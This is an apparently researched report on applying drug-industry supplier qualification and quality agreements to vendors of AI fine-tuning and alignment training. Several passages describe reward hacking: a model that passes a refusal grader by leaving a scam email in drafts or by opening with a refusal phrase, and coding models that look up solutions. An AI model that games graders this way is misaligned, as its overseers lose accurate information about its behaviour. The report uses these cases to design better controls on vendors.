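# Supplier qualification for fine-tuning and alignment vendors: what outsourced drug manufacturing can teach

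## What is outsourced alignment training, and how do drug makers qualify a supplier?

Alignment training is the part of an AI model's training meant to make it behave as intended, for example honestly, safely and within its instructions. A firm outsources this training when it pays another company, the vendor, to supply example answers, ratings or simulated tasks, or to run the training itself. The buyer is the firm that orders the training and deploys the model. Supplier qualification is the buyer's process for deciding that a vendor is fit for this work and checking that it stays fit.

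Drug companies have practised supplier qualification for decades because they often pay contractors to make their medicines but remain legally responsible for the result. AI developers now buy training on a large scale, with far fewer procedures for qualifying suppliers. Looking at a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, doesn't show what it learned in training, just as looking at a tablet doesn't show whether it was made properly.

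### How the training works

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes it as customizing a model to do a given task better than the original did. The task can be to behave in a certain way. For example, a bank might want its assistant to refuse to write an email that impersonates the bank to steal passwords, but still explain to a worried customer how such emails work.

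The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good output. A vendor's worker writes the fraudulent request and then the ideal reply, perhaps a short refusal with an offer to explain the warning signs. The bank's model trains on many such pairs.

To produce preference data, a rater sees two replies to the same request and marks the better one. Enough of these choices can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. The bank's model is then trained to score well with the reward model. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The results depend a good deal on the vendor's instructions to its raters. If the vendor stresses politeness and says little about fraud, raters may prefer a courteous scam email to a curt refusal.

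A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting in which a model acts and earns rewards for the results. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define the environment as the actions the model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effects. Each task in the environment has a prompt and a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores the output. For the bank, the environment might be a mock office with an inbox, a customer list and a send button. The prompt would be an instruction to send the fraudulent email to forty customers. The grader would check the outbox and give a score of 1 if nothing was sent and 0 if anything was.

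Suppose the model makes eight attempts and refuses in three, for an average score of 0.375. A common family of methods compares each attempt with that average. Each refusal scores 0.625 above it and each other attempt scores 0.375 below, so the training program adjusts the weights to make replies like the refusals more likely. If all eight attempts earn the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. This is why several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks a model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

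The outbox grader also gives a score of 1 to a model that writes the whole scam email and leaves it in the drafts folder for the user to copy. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. A grader that searched for the words "I can't help with that" would be worse, since a model could open with the phrase and then help. The scores alone would not distinguish either trick from a real refusal. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Their examples came from coding, where a model might look up the solution or inspect later versions of the code that already contained the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against such tricks.

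### Four kinds of vendor

The oldest part of the trade supplies people who write and rate answers, as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake do. A report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya through two Mercor projects. In the first, several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. In the second project, she read real conversations between users and a chatbot and judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. The buyer of such work receives a file of prompts, answers, scores and criteria.

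Makers of RL environments deliver software, often as a self-contained package, including tasks and graders, that the buyer can run on its own machines. Many environments are copies of familiar products such as a spreadsheet program, a travel site or an office chat tool. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Quality varies widely, and one lab researcher complained to them of "a large amount of useless bad environments". Vendors also sell many environments to more than one lab, because an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. A flaw in a shared grader could therefore affect several developers' models at once.

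Hosted fine-tuning platforms rent out the computing equipment for training. Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, opened its Tinker service to general use in December 2025. The customer writes a short training script, and Tinker runs it across many graphics processors. To save computing power, it uses a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. SiliconANGLE reports that Tinker can save checkpoints (copies of the model's weights during training) at regular intervals and that customers can send test prompts to the model while it trains. Both features matter for control of the work. According to the investor site Contrary Research, Tinker handles supervised fine-tuning, reward models and learning from human feedback, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was among its first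 users. Because the customer controls the data and the objective while the vendor runs the equipment, this is the nearest thing in AI to a contract factory working from the customer's own recipe.

Some firms offer to run the whole training and hand back a finished model. Public evidence about them is thinner. *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, counts more than 25 startups building around reinforcement fine-tuning. Most of them also sell environments, graders, tools for making data, and systems for evaluation and monitoring. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, from EconoTimes, summarizes one worked case, which Mercor published as a guide in September 2026. Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. The model's first-try success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose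 from 16.11% to 27.29%. A buyer of a finished model may see little more than before-and-after scores like these.

One company can fill several of these roles. Mercor began by supplying people, and in July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a maker of simulated workplaces. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor's experts write the tasks and scoring criteria, and Deeptune builds the applications in which the tasks run. A buyer that approved Mercor in 2025 as a source of rated answers could now be getting software from it too, which needs a different kind of check.

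### How much money is involved

The firmest figures come from Mercor's own accounts. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report in The Information that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that reportedly came from developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors who do the work. The often-quoted figure of $2 billion a year, which Lazarus also gives, is June's revenue pace extended over twelve months. Investors expect more growth, and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports a November funding round that valued the company at double its valuation about a year earlier.

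The best-known figure for spending on RL environments comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected 2026 research computing bill of around $19 billion, so purchased environments remain a modest part of training costs. Chinese labs add to demand. EconoTimes cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

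None of these sums separates out alignment training, and most of the demand that Barber and Denain describe is for coding and office work. But safety data also passes through the same vendors. Lazarus reports that records stolen from Mercor in March 2026 revealed how Anthropic labels this data. Alignment training is also harder to separate from skills training than the budgets suggest. An environment bought to teach bookkeeping rewards conduct as well as skill, and if its grader rewards a faked reconciliation, the model gets practice in faking.

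### How the law treats contracted drug making

In American drug regulation, the buyer is the "owner" and the vendor is the "contract facility". *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a contract facility as a party that performs one or more manufacturing operations for an owner. The definition covers facilities that do chemical synthesis, filling, sterilization or packaging, as well as laboratories that only run tests.

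Both parties work under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the legally required minimum for how drugs are made and tested in the United States. The rules govern the process, requiring suitable raw materials, calibrated equipment, trained staff, written procedures, and an investigation when something departs from them. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains why the process matters. Testing uses up tablets that would otherwise go to patients, so a manufacturer may test only 100 from a batch of 2 million, and confidence in the rest has to come from how the factory made them. "Current" means that manufacturers must also keep up to date, because equipment that was excellent twenty years ago may be inadequate today.

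A drug maker's quality unit is the staff with authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished batches. FDA states that when an owner hires a contractor, the owner's quality unit remains legally responsible for approving or rejecting what the contractor makes, including the final release. The contractor has its own duties under CGMP and needs its own quality unit. The owner and contractor may divide up the tasks, but neither can transfer its legal responsibility to the other.

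A manufacturer that breaks these rules produces drugs that are legally "adulterated." Under the federal statute, printed in govinfo's *Adulterated drugs and devices*, a drug is adulterated if it contains filth or decomposed matter, or if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to good manufacturing practice. FDA says a drug adulterated in this second way may still meet its specifications, and it usually advises patients to keep taking their medicine. But shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is illegal, and FDA can ask a court to have the stock seized or to order the company to stop violating the rules, even without direct evidence that the drug performs badly.

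AI has no counterpart to the idea of adulteration, which is perhaps the part of the drug system least familiar to a software buyer. Suppose the bank's assistant passes every refusal test, but the vendor cannot say which raters produced the data or which version of the grader scored the attempts. If the same rule applied to AI, the model would be unfit for release for that reason alone.

FDA enforces the rules through inspections. If an investigator sees conditions that may amount to violations, he or she gives the company's management a list of them on Form 483 at the end of the visit. FDA explains in its answers to common questions about the form that the list is not exhaustive, since investigators note only what they saw, and is not a final finding that the company broke the law. The agency considers the form together with a fuller inspection report, the evidence gathered on site and the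 company's reply when deciding on further action. According to draft FDA guidance quoted in a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the reply "may be the primary or a key component" in that decision.

A warning letter is more serious. According to FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency sends one when it believes it has found significant violations, and the letter identifies the concerns and gives the company a chance to address them. FDA posts these letters on its website, where a contractor's other customers can read them.

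### The qualification cycle in ICH Q10

Inspectors visit only occasionally, and the owner does the routine work of controlling a contractor. The standard outline of that work is ICH Q10, an international guideline. The International Conference on Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry, endorsed it in June 2008 and recommended it for adoption in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The American edition is FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009). Much of its content for manufacturing sites was already law in each region, and the rest is optional.

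Under Q10, the pharmaceutical company is "ultimately responsible" for having processes that control outsourced work and purchased materials. The guideline lists four such processes, and all should take account of risk, so that the company puts more effort where a fault would do more harm.

The cycle starts before any contract, when the owner uses audits, evaluations of materials or other qualification criteria to assess whether the supplier is suitable and competent. A buyer of rated answers would similarly ask who the vendor's raters are, how they learn the task, and whether they do the work themselves. A researcher at a newer AI lab asked Barber and Denain how anyone makes sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs" (large language models) to produce what they sell as human work. Training can also be rushed. Katya's second job offer required her to sign the contract and join an induction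 call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening.

Next, the parties define who is responsible for each quality-related activity and how they will communicate. Q10 recommends putting this in a written agreement for outsourced operations. FDA's own guidance also recommends a written agreement but doesn't require one. It advises the parties to keep the agreement separate from the commercial contract and to have people from both quality units help draft it. In Katya's first project, by contrast, the people who decided what an ideal answer looked like did not know what the model was for.

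Once work begins, the owner monitors and reviews the contractor's performance and makes sure any essential improvements are made. An approval reflects the vendor at one date, so the owner has to keep checking that it is still justified. This matters in alignment training, where a vendor can double in size within months and staff a project in an afternoon with people it has never worked with.

In the last process, the owner monitors incoming ingredients and materials to ensure that they come from approved sources through the agreed supply chain. This is narrower than testing the goods because it covers only their origin. The Mercor breach shows why origin matters in AI as well. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. Hackers planted malicious code in the library, and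 Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The attackers stole an estimated four terabytes of data. An AI developer could have examined Mercor carefully without ever hearing of LiteLLM. No report suggests that anyone altered training data, but a compromised component like this could give attackers a way to do so.

### What AI buyers use instead

AI developers publish little about how they choose vendors. They can use the ordinary tools of technology purchasing. A security certificate records an outside auditor's view of how a firm protects data, but doesn't assess the quality of its raters or graders. A questionnaire relies on the vendor's description of itself. A paid pilot, in which the vendor delivers a small batch before the buyer commits to a large one, comes closest to Q10's evaluation of materials, although a vendor can assign its best people to the pilot and others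 to the main order.

*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, gives the most specific account of current practice. It reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, run ablations (training with and without a given body of data and comparing the results), and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor. Ablations are better than a factory audit in one respect, because the buyer measures the effect on its own product, but they detect only what the buyer thinks to measure. In the bank's case, an ablation scored by the outbox grader would show an increase in refusals but miss the scam emails in the drafts folder.

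Blacklisting a vendor also requires having another one to use. After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, counted Meta as a lost customer. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its relationship with the company since the breach, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause. Lazarus suggested that Mercor grew after the breach either because its customers are loyal or because no other vendor can serve them at this scale. If the second explanation is right, a buyer may keep using a vendor even after finding serious faults.

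A limited search found no regime for alignment vendors equivalent to the one drug makers use. Individual buyers may have strict private procedures, but there appears to be no shared standard for qualifying a vendor, and no public record where one buyer could learn of faults that another had found.

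## What would a quality agreement for alignment training say?

A quality agreement is the written division of quality tasks that Q10 recommends for outsourced work. In American drug manufacturing, the parties cannot negotiate away the owner's duty to approve or reject what the contractor makes. Federal regulation 21 CFR 211.22(a), printed in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, assigns that duty to the owner's quality unit. The regulation also gives the unit authority to review production records and requires the company to put the unit's duties in writing.

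FDA's 2016 guidance on contract manufacturing starts from that rule and then covers everything else the two parties need to settle. Anyone writing a version for alignment training has to work by analogy, without a regulator's backing.

### Who approves the finished model

In 2018 FDA inspected Vilvet Pharmaceutical, a Pennsylvania company that paid a contractor to make and package its drugs. Their quality agreement made both companies responsible for complying with the approval rule but left the contractor to approve or reject every product. FDA still held Vilvet ultimately responsible in its warning letter, *Vilvet Pharmaceutical* (2019). Vilvet was not doing a final review of each batch, and at the time of the inspection it had assigned no person or department to do the quality unit's work.

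An owner can also fail by ignoring what its contractor reports. FDA's *Private Label Skin Care, Inc* (2025) describes an owner of several skin products that kept distributing affected batches after its contractor told it about elevated impurities. The owner recalled them only after FDA raised the matter in a call. The contractor is responsible for quality too. RAPS's *FDA warns contract manufacturer for GMP violations* reports that FDA told one contractor, Cosmetic Manufacturers Pty, that it was responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of its agreement with its customer.

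European rules differ on both points. *Warning Letter*, a trade-press comment on the Vilvet case, notes that European good manufacturing practice would let a company assign final approval to an outside partner. But the article *Outsourced operations* in a European Union directive requires a written contract, whereas FDA only recommends one. Even so, the lawyer Cormier (2016) wrote in *FDA Issues Final Quality Agreement Guidance* that such agreements were already becoming standard practice in the United States.

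For alignment training, the American rule on approval seems the better model. The vendor earns its fee on delivery and may never see the model in use, whereas the buyer knows who its users are and what could harm them. The buyer would therefore name people who can refuse a checkpoint and whose own launch date doesn't depend on the decision. The technical set-up also has to keep each new checkpoint from users until those people approve it, so the vendor's platform can't send checkpoints straight to the buyer's live application.

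Those people must also do the reviewing themselves. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes a drug maker that used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. When inspectors told the company that it had skipped a legally required step, the company replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the step. FDA now expects an authorized person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any such output. The same term would suit an alignment vendor that uses a language model to draft its rating instructions or scoring criteria.

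### The headings of the agreement

FDA expects most quality agreements to contain a statement of scope, definitions, a way to resolve disagreements, the division of manufacturing activities, and terms for revising the document. Prices, confidentiality, delivery terms and limits on liability belong in the commercial contract. Cormier's practical reason for keeping the two separate is that FDA inspectors intend to read the quality agreement. AI buyers have no such inspector, but a separate document would still let engineers and rating managers read the terms they must follow without seeing the prices.

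Terms would probably be harder to define for training than for tablet-making. The bank's grader, for example, counted a scam email left in the drafts folder as a refusal. If the bank and its vendor had first agreed on what "refusal" meant, they might have caught this problem before anyone wrote the grader.

The division of activities has six headings, plus change control. Under quality unit activities, FDA wants the parties to settle who releases the product, who contacts whom, when the owner may audit, and what the contractor reports about inspections. Vilvet's contractor had agreed in writing to report process changes, and a Vilvet accounts manager told the inspector that the contractor would also phone or email about failed tests. But Vilvet had no procedure for handling those results, and its telephone number for product complaints led to a voicemail box. A training agreement should therefore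 name the person at the buyer who receives warnings and specify what that person must do, such as withdrawing the affected checkpoint until the quality unit decides.

The next heading is facilities and equipment, where FDA asks for the address of each site, the work done there, and the party responsible for validating and maintaining the equipment, including computer systems. In training, the "site" would be the cloud account, the region, the hardware, and the places or platforms where raters work. To qualify the equipment, a vendor could rerun a small training job with a known result before starting the real one. It could also check that a simulated environment resets completely between attempts, so that the model can't find answers left over from an earlier attempt.

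FDA also wants the parties to agree how a contractor that serves several owners will prevent cross-contamination. Hosted fine-tuning has a close equivalent, because two customers who use LoRA can share one base model, and an error in loading the added weights could give one customer the behaviour trained for the other.

In drug manufacturing, the quality agreement assigns responsibility for setting material specifications, checking suppliers, sampling deliveries, and keeping unapproved stock apart from approved stock. FDA doesn't expect it to describe the whole supply chain of every ingredient. In alignment training, the materials include the base model, prompts, ratings, scoring criteria, and any environments bought from third parties. Until the buyer finishes its checks, new data would stay quarantined in a folder the training program cannot read.

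A quality agreement needs separate terms for raters, since their judgement becomes part of the product. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance*, a draft from a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, suggests asking vendors how they recruit workers, whether the workers' experience fits the task, and how they check that workers have understood it. It also advises buyers to give notice of changed requirements early enough for the vendor to retrain people. This guidance is mainly meant to protect workers, but most of it would also improve the ratings. A rater given 45 minutes' notice of a project, for example, is unlikely to apply its criteria well.

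The product-specific terms in a drug quality agreement cover specifications, batch numbers, expiry dates, process validation and access for the owner's staff. For alignment training, the specification would be a written account of how the model should behave, including in hard cases. Data could also have a retest date, since ratings of medical answers might teach outdated advice once a regulator adds a warning to a common drug. FDA also recommends that the owner explain how it developed the product and that the contractor share what it learns by making it. An alignment vendor learns where raters disagree, which is often where the specification is unclear. It can report this to the owner only if the raters know what the specification is for, and Katya, the worker on Mercor's projects, did not know what hers was for.

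Under laboratory controls, FDA recommends procedures for sending the owner *all* test results. This matters in training because a buyer who sees only the best of twelve checkpoints learns little about how reliable the vendor's process is, and the best score may be partly luck. The parties should also verify that a test works the same way at the vendor and at the buyer. Before testing anything new, they could both run it on a reference model they already know, with the same prompt format, sampling settings and grader version, and compare scores.

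PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, has drafted similar rules for AI used in drug manufacturing. Its *Annex 22* would require a manufacturer to review a model's training and testing documents even if a supplier did all the work. Staff who train the model would have no access to the test data, and the manufacturer would record how many times that data had been used. The annex excludes large language models from critical uses and was still a draft in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). But an alignment contract could adopt its rule separating trainers from test data almost unchanged.

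The last of these headings, documentation, covers who reviews and approves each document, who may alter it, and who keeps the originals. FDA wants electronic records to be immediately retrievable for as long as the regulations require. An AI buyer would need to keep that access after the contract ends and after any change in the vendor's ownership, such as Mercor's purchase of Deeptune. Whether a training record accurately describes the run matters more than which fields it includes.

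### Which changes need approval

FDA regards quality and change control as the most critical parts of the agreement. Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes need review or approval before anyone makes them. FDA lets the parties decide which changes the owner should approve in advance and which the contractor may make without notice. The guidance lists kinds of change to consider, including changes to components and their suppliers, locations, manufacturing processes, test procedures, major equipment, and other products that use the same production line.

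A training agreement would need its own list, starting with the base model. The same preference data can produce different behaviour on a different model, and a developer may update a model without changing its name, so the agreement should identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes.

Any change to the grader, even a bug fix, alters what earns a reward and makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. The buyer should approve such changes in advance and have the vendor score a fixed set of old outputs with both versions of the grader.

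Changes to data filters look more harmless than they are. A filter that a vendor installs to remove toxic text may also remove the fraudulent and dangerous requests that the model was supposed to learn to refuse. The remaining data would look cleaner, but it would contain fewer of the examples the buyer cared about.

The agreement should distinguish replacing individual raters from changing the makeup of the pool. Replacing one nurse with another changes little, but replacing nurses with general raters, or moving the work to a country with different medical practice, could change which answers raters prefer. For training code, the agreement should similarly distinguish changes to settings that affect learning, such as the size of each weight update, from repairs that only keep the machines running. Even a repair should be followed by a short comparison run, because numerical software can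 change results in ways its authors didn't intend.

A subcontractor can change several of these things at once. The European directive bars a drug contractor from subcontracting any of the work without the owner's written authorization, and an AI buyer could adopt that term unchanged. The term would have to cover individual projects as well as companies, since the people doing the work can change between projects.

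Waiting overnight for approval during a large training run leaves expensive computers idle. The parties could agree in advance on a list of permitted repairs, so that an engineer can restart a crashed run from its last checkpoint without asking. For everything else, PIC/S offers a workable default. Under its draft, the manufacturer would document every change, assess whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest. The vendor could then make many changes quickly, provided it always records its reasons.

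### FDA's five cases

FDA ends its guidance with five hypothetical cases based on situations its investigators often meet. In the first, a contractor makes an injectable drug on broken equipment with leaking seals. The agreement makes the owner responsible for maintenance, but the owner hasn't done any. FDA would fault the contractor for continuing to manufacture and could fault the owner for poor oversight. In a training contract, the equivalent might be a grader that the buyer promised to maintain. After a software update, the grader starts giving full marks to empty answers, and the vendor notices but keeps training. Under the drug rule, the buyer's ownership of the grader would not excuse the vendor.

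The second case is the most useful one for AI. A contractor adds reclaimed powder to a drug without recording it. The contractor argues that its batch records are compliant because they follow the quality agreement, but FDA considers them a violation because they don't describe the real process. An alignment vendor might likewise top up a set of new ratings with 3,000 old ones from another project. If the agreed form has a field for new ratings but none for reused ones, the vendor can fill it in as agreed and still give a false picture of the run, and a buyer who checks the form against the agreement will find nothing wrong. The agreement should require the vendor to record everything that went into the training, whether or not the form has a place for it.

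In the third, a testing laboratory repeatedly reports passing results when its analyses showed failures. The owner's written procedure requires it to audit such laboratories every two years, but it hasn't audited this one. The equivalent in AI is a firm that runs safety tests on a model and sends the buyer better scores than the model earned. The buyer could guard against this by asking for the model's answers along with the scores and rescoring a sample itself.

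FDA follows such problems back to the owner. The Medicine Maker's *Don’t forget to check your CMO* reports that FDA found fabricated laboratory records and visibly dirty gowns at Brassica, an eye-drug contractor. FDA then inspected the American buyer, AACE Pharmaceuticals, which received its own warning letter.

The laboratory in the fourth case uses the test method from the owner's approved drug application and gets several out-of-specification results, which fall outside limits set in advance. Some duplicate samples also disagree. The laboratory blames its sample preparation, never clearly identifies the problem, and keeps using the method. It says correcting the method isn't its job. FDA says the laboratory must investigate even when the owner wrote the method. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position if it ran a buyer's safety test twice on one checkpoint, got 96% and then 88%,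 and blamed prompt formatting for the difference.

In the fifth case, the contractor at first acts responsibly. It tells the owner that the powder in a product is separating, tries to fix the equipment, and concludes that it needs to redesign the process and change some components. The agreement requires the owner's approval, and the owner refuses. The contractor carries on with the flawed process, which puts it in violation. Suppose an alignment vendor discovers that its raters have been rewarding false reassurance. It asks to rewrite the instructions and collect the ratings again, and the buyer refuses because of a launch date.

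The buyer's right to approve changes has made things worse here, because it lets the buyer block the repair while the run continues. A training agreement should therefore let the vendor stop work without penalty when it has reported a serious fault and the buyer has refused the fix. The Society for Computers and Law's template *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (SCL AI Group, 2024) already contains a section on suspension events where such a term could go.

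### A worked example

Fernhill, an invented firm, runs a chat service that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. It hires Quillon, also invented, for preference tuning. Quillon will recruit 60 nurses to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on their choices, tune the base model Fernhill has chosen against that reward model, and return a checkpoint. FDA lets drug companies set out their duties as charts, matrices or prose, and one page would be enough for Fernhill and Quillon.

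| Activity | Who performs it | Who approves it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the behaviour specification | Fernhill's clinicians | Fernhill's quality unit | Quillon's project lead |
| Choose the base model and record its hash | Fernhill's engineers | Fernhill's quality unit | Quillon's engineers |
| Write the rating instructions | Quillon, with Fernhill's clinicians | Fernhill's quality unit | Every rater |
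| Recruit and train raters | Quillon | Quillon's quality unit, using Fernhill's criteria | Fernhill's quality unit |
| Collect and filter ratings | Quillon | Quillon's quality unit | Fernhill's data team, including what the filter removed |
| Admit ratings to training | Fernhill's data team | Fernhill's quality unit | Quillon's engineers |
| Train the reward model | Quillon's engineers | Both quality units | Fernhill's clinicians |
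| Tune the model | Quillon's engineers | Quillon's quality unit, before the start | Fernhill's engineers |
| Change the base model, grader, filters, training settings, rater qualifications or a subcontractor | Whoever proposes the change | Both quality units, in advance | Fernhill's clinicians |
| Replace a rater with one equally qualified, or make a repair on the agreed list | Quillon | Quillon's quality unit | Fernhill, in a weekly log |
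| Stop a run over a suspected fault | Either party | Nobody | Both quality units, the same day |
| Investigate a fault | The party whose work it affected | Both quality units | Other customers, if they use the same component |
| Test the checkpoint on unseen questions | Fernhill's test team | Fernhill's quality unit | Quillon, which gets the results but not the questions |
| Release the checkpoint to users | Fernhill's engineers | Fernhill's quality unit alone | Quillon's project lead |

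Suppose eleven nurses leave in the third week and Quillon wants to replace them with general raters. This would change the rater qualifications, so both quality units must approve it in advance. Fernhill's unit asks for a trial in which nurses and general raters judge the same 200 pairs of answers. The two groups agree on 180 pairs, or 90%, which seems good enough.

The unit then separates out the 30 pairs that concern possible emergencies. The two groups agree on 16 of those, about 53%, which is close to chance. They agree on 96% of the other 170 pairs. In most of the 14 emergency disagreements, the general raters preferred the more soothing answer. Fernhill therefore lets the general raters rate ordinary questions and keeps the emergency ones for nurses. Without the table, Quillon might have filled the eleven places that afternoon and accurately reported that it still had 60 raters.

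A table like this works only if people use it. In an interview for PharmaSource's *FDA scrutiny is exposing a CDMO quality oversight crisis*, a drug-industry expert complains that companies put their quality agreements in a document repository and leave them there, and that most are worded too vaguely to enforce. "The same day" is easier to enforce than "promptly". Fernhill and Quillon should also revise the page whenever they change how they work, and test the warning procedure once before they need it.

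### Is alignment training too experimental?

A team doing alignment training may change its reward model twice in a week because the last version failed. This looks more like research than making tablets. A rule that fixed the training recipe would prevent the team from learning anything. FDA's guidance does not cover research and development or the manufacture of drugs for clinical trials.

But FDA also calls quality agreements "extremely valuable" in contract research and development, and suggests that many of the same principles could apply there. The European Union goes further in its rules on drugs made for clinical trials. The chapter *Good Manufacturing Practice* (2017) requires a written contract for outsourced manufacturing and forbids the contractor to subcontract without written consent. Regulators evidently think it can be clear who is responsible for making a product even while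 people are still experimenting with it.

The research exemption is also less suitable for AI than for drugs. A drug company can discard an experimental batch and make the commercial one from fresh ingredients, but AI developers often continue training from an experimental checkpoint. Something the model learned from a faulty grader in the second week may therefore survive in the version that users get.

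The parties could handle this with two levels of control. During exploration, the vendor changes what it likes and records each change. Once the buyer picks a checkpoint as the basis for release, full change control begins, and the buyer's quality unit reviews that checkpoint's recorded history. If the history has gaps, the vendor restarts from the original base model. That could be costly, so the vendor has a good reason to keep the log.

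### Can a vendor warn one customer without exposing another?

Alignment vendors often serve competing developers, each of which wants its data, methods and plans kept secret. A duty to report faults could force a vendor to reveal some of this. If a vendor tells one developer about a flaw in an environment that simulates legal research, that developer may guess that a rival is training a legal assistant.

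Drug contractors have the same problem, and American regulation limits how much secrecy they can claim. Under 21 CFR 200.10 (eCFR, *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers*), FDA treats a contractor's site as an extension of the owner's. It reserves the right to tell the owner about any inspection findings that bear specifically on the legal compliance of the owner's product, and it considers a contractor to have authorized this by accepting the work. FDA also does not accept that a contractor can withhold the results of validation studies, which show whether its test methods work, from the owner as trade secrets.

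FDA's guidance on quality agreements adds that the parties should settle when and how a contractor will report objectionable conditions found during inspections and audits, since contractors often have several customers. For AI, the agreement could separate facts about a shared component from facts about a customer. If one lab finds that version 4 of a spreadsheet environment gives full marks to an empty file with the right name, the vendor would tell every lab that bought that version. The warning would describe the flaw and the affected dates, but omit the finding lab's name, prompts and model scores. Each customer would consent to this when signing. Each lab would give up a small advantage by sharing the faults it finds, but would learn about the faults its rivals find.

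Separate storage, access keys and training files for each customer would deal with most of the remaining risk. Raters are harder to separate. One who works for two labs may carry one lab's idea of a good answer into the other's project, but forbidding raters to work for both could leave a vendor short of specialists. The buyer could pay for a dedicated group of raters on sensitive projects, and on ordinary ones it could at least ask how many raters also work for a competitor. Some warnings will still identify a customer, especially when a component has only two buyers. The agreement should say whether the warning or the customer's confidentiality takes priority in those cases, and the warning should take priority if the fault could harm users.

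### What AI contracts already cover

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest legal equivalent to a quality agreement in AI. Article 25(4), as set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system (a legal category with extra duties) and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, though suppliers of general-purpose models are not. An open-source library like the one behind Mercor's breach would probably be exempt.

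The Act says little about what such an agreement should contain. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Schnurr (2026) sees some benefit in that flexibility but warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if the duty to share information seems uncertain or excessive. One of Schnurr's scenarios is close to outsourced alignment training. A company fine-tunes a model on a cloud service with data from a specialist supplier. The company has a contract with the cloud provider but perhaps none with the model's maker or the data supplier, so it may have no direct right to request information from either.

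*60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the same gap in technology contracts, where audit rights often do not reach the company that made the underlying model. The firm advises buyers to ask vendors for at least a good-faith effort to enforce audit rights against their subcontractors, or else for whatever reports the model's maker provides. Such reports would be a weak substitute in Fernhill's case, since a general security report wouldn't reveal whether the base model had already learned to soothe people with chest pain.

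The most detailed published terms are the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). They are non-binding templates for public bodies, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The supplier must keep a documented quality management system, including procedures for collecting, labelling and filtering data. It must also test against measures and thresholds set beforehand, hand over the documentation, and immediately correct any departure from the terms. A lighter version for other AI systems has no quality system requirement, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, so a buyer of alignment training would do better to start from the high-risk version.

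These clauses resemble a drug quality agreement in much of their detail, but they leave the main decision to the supplier rather than the buyer. The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and assesses its own system's compliance. Delivery occurs when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that the clauses also omit acceptance by the buyer, payment and liability. A public body can write an acceptance procedure into its main contract, but if it relies on the model clauses alone, it has roughly the arrangement for which FDA criticized Vilvet.

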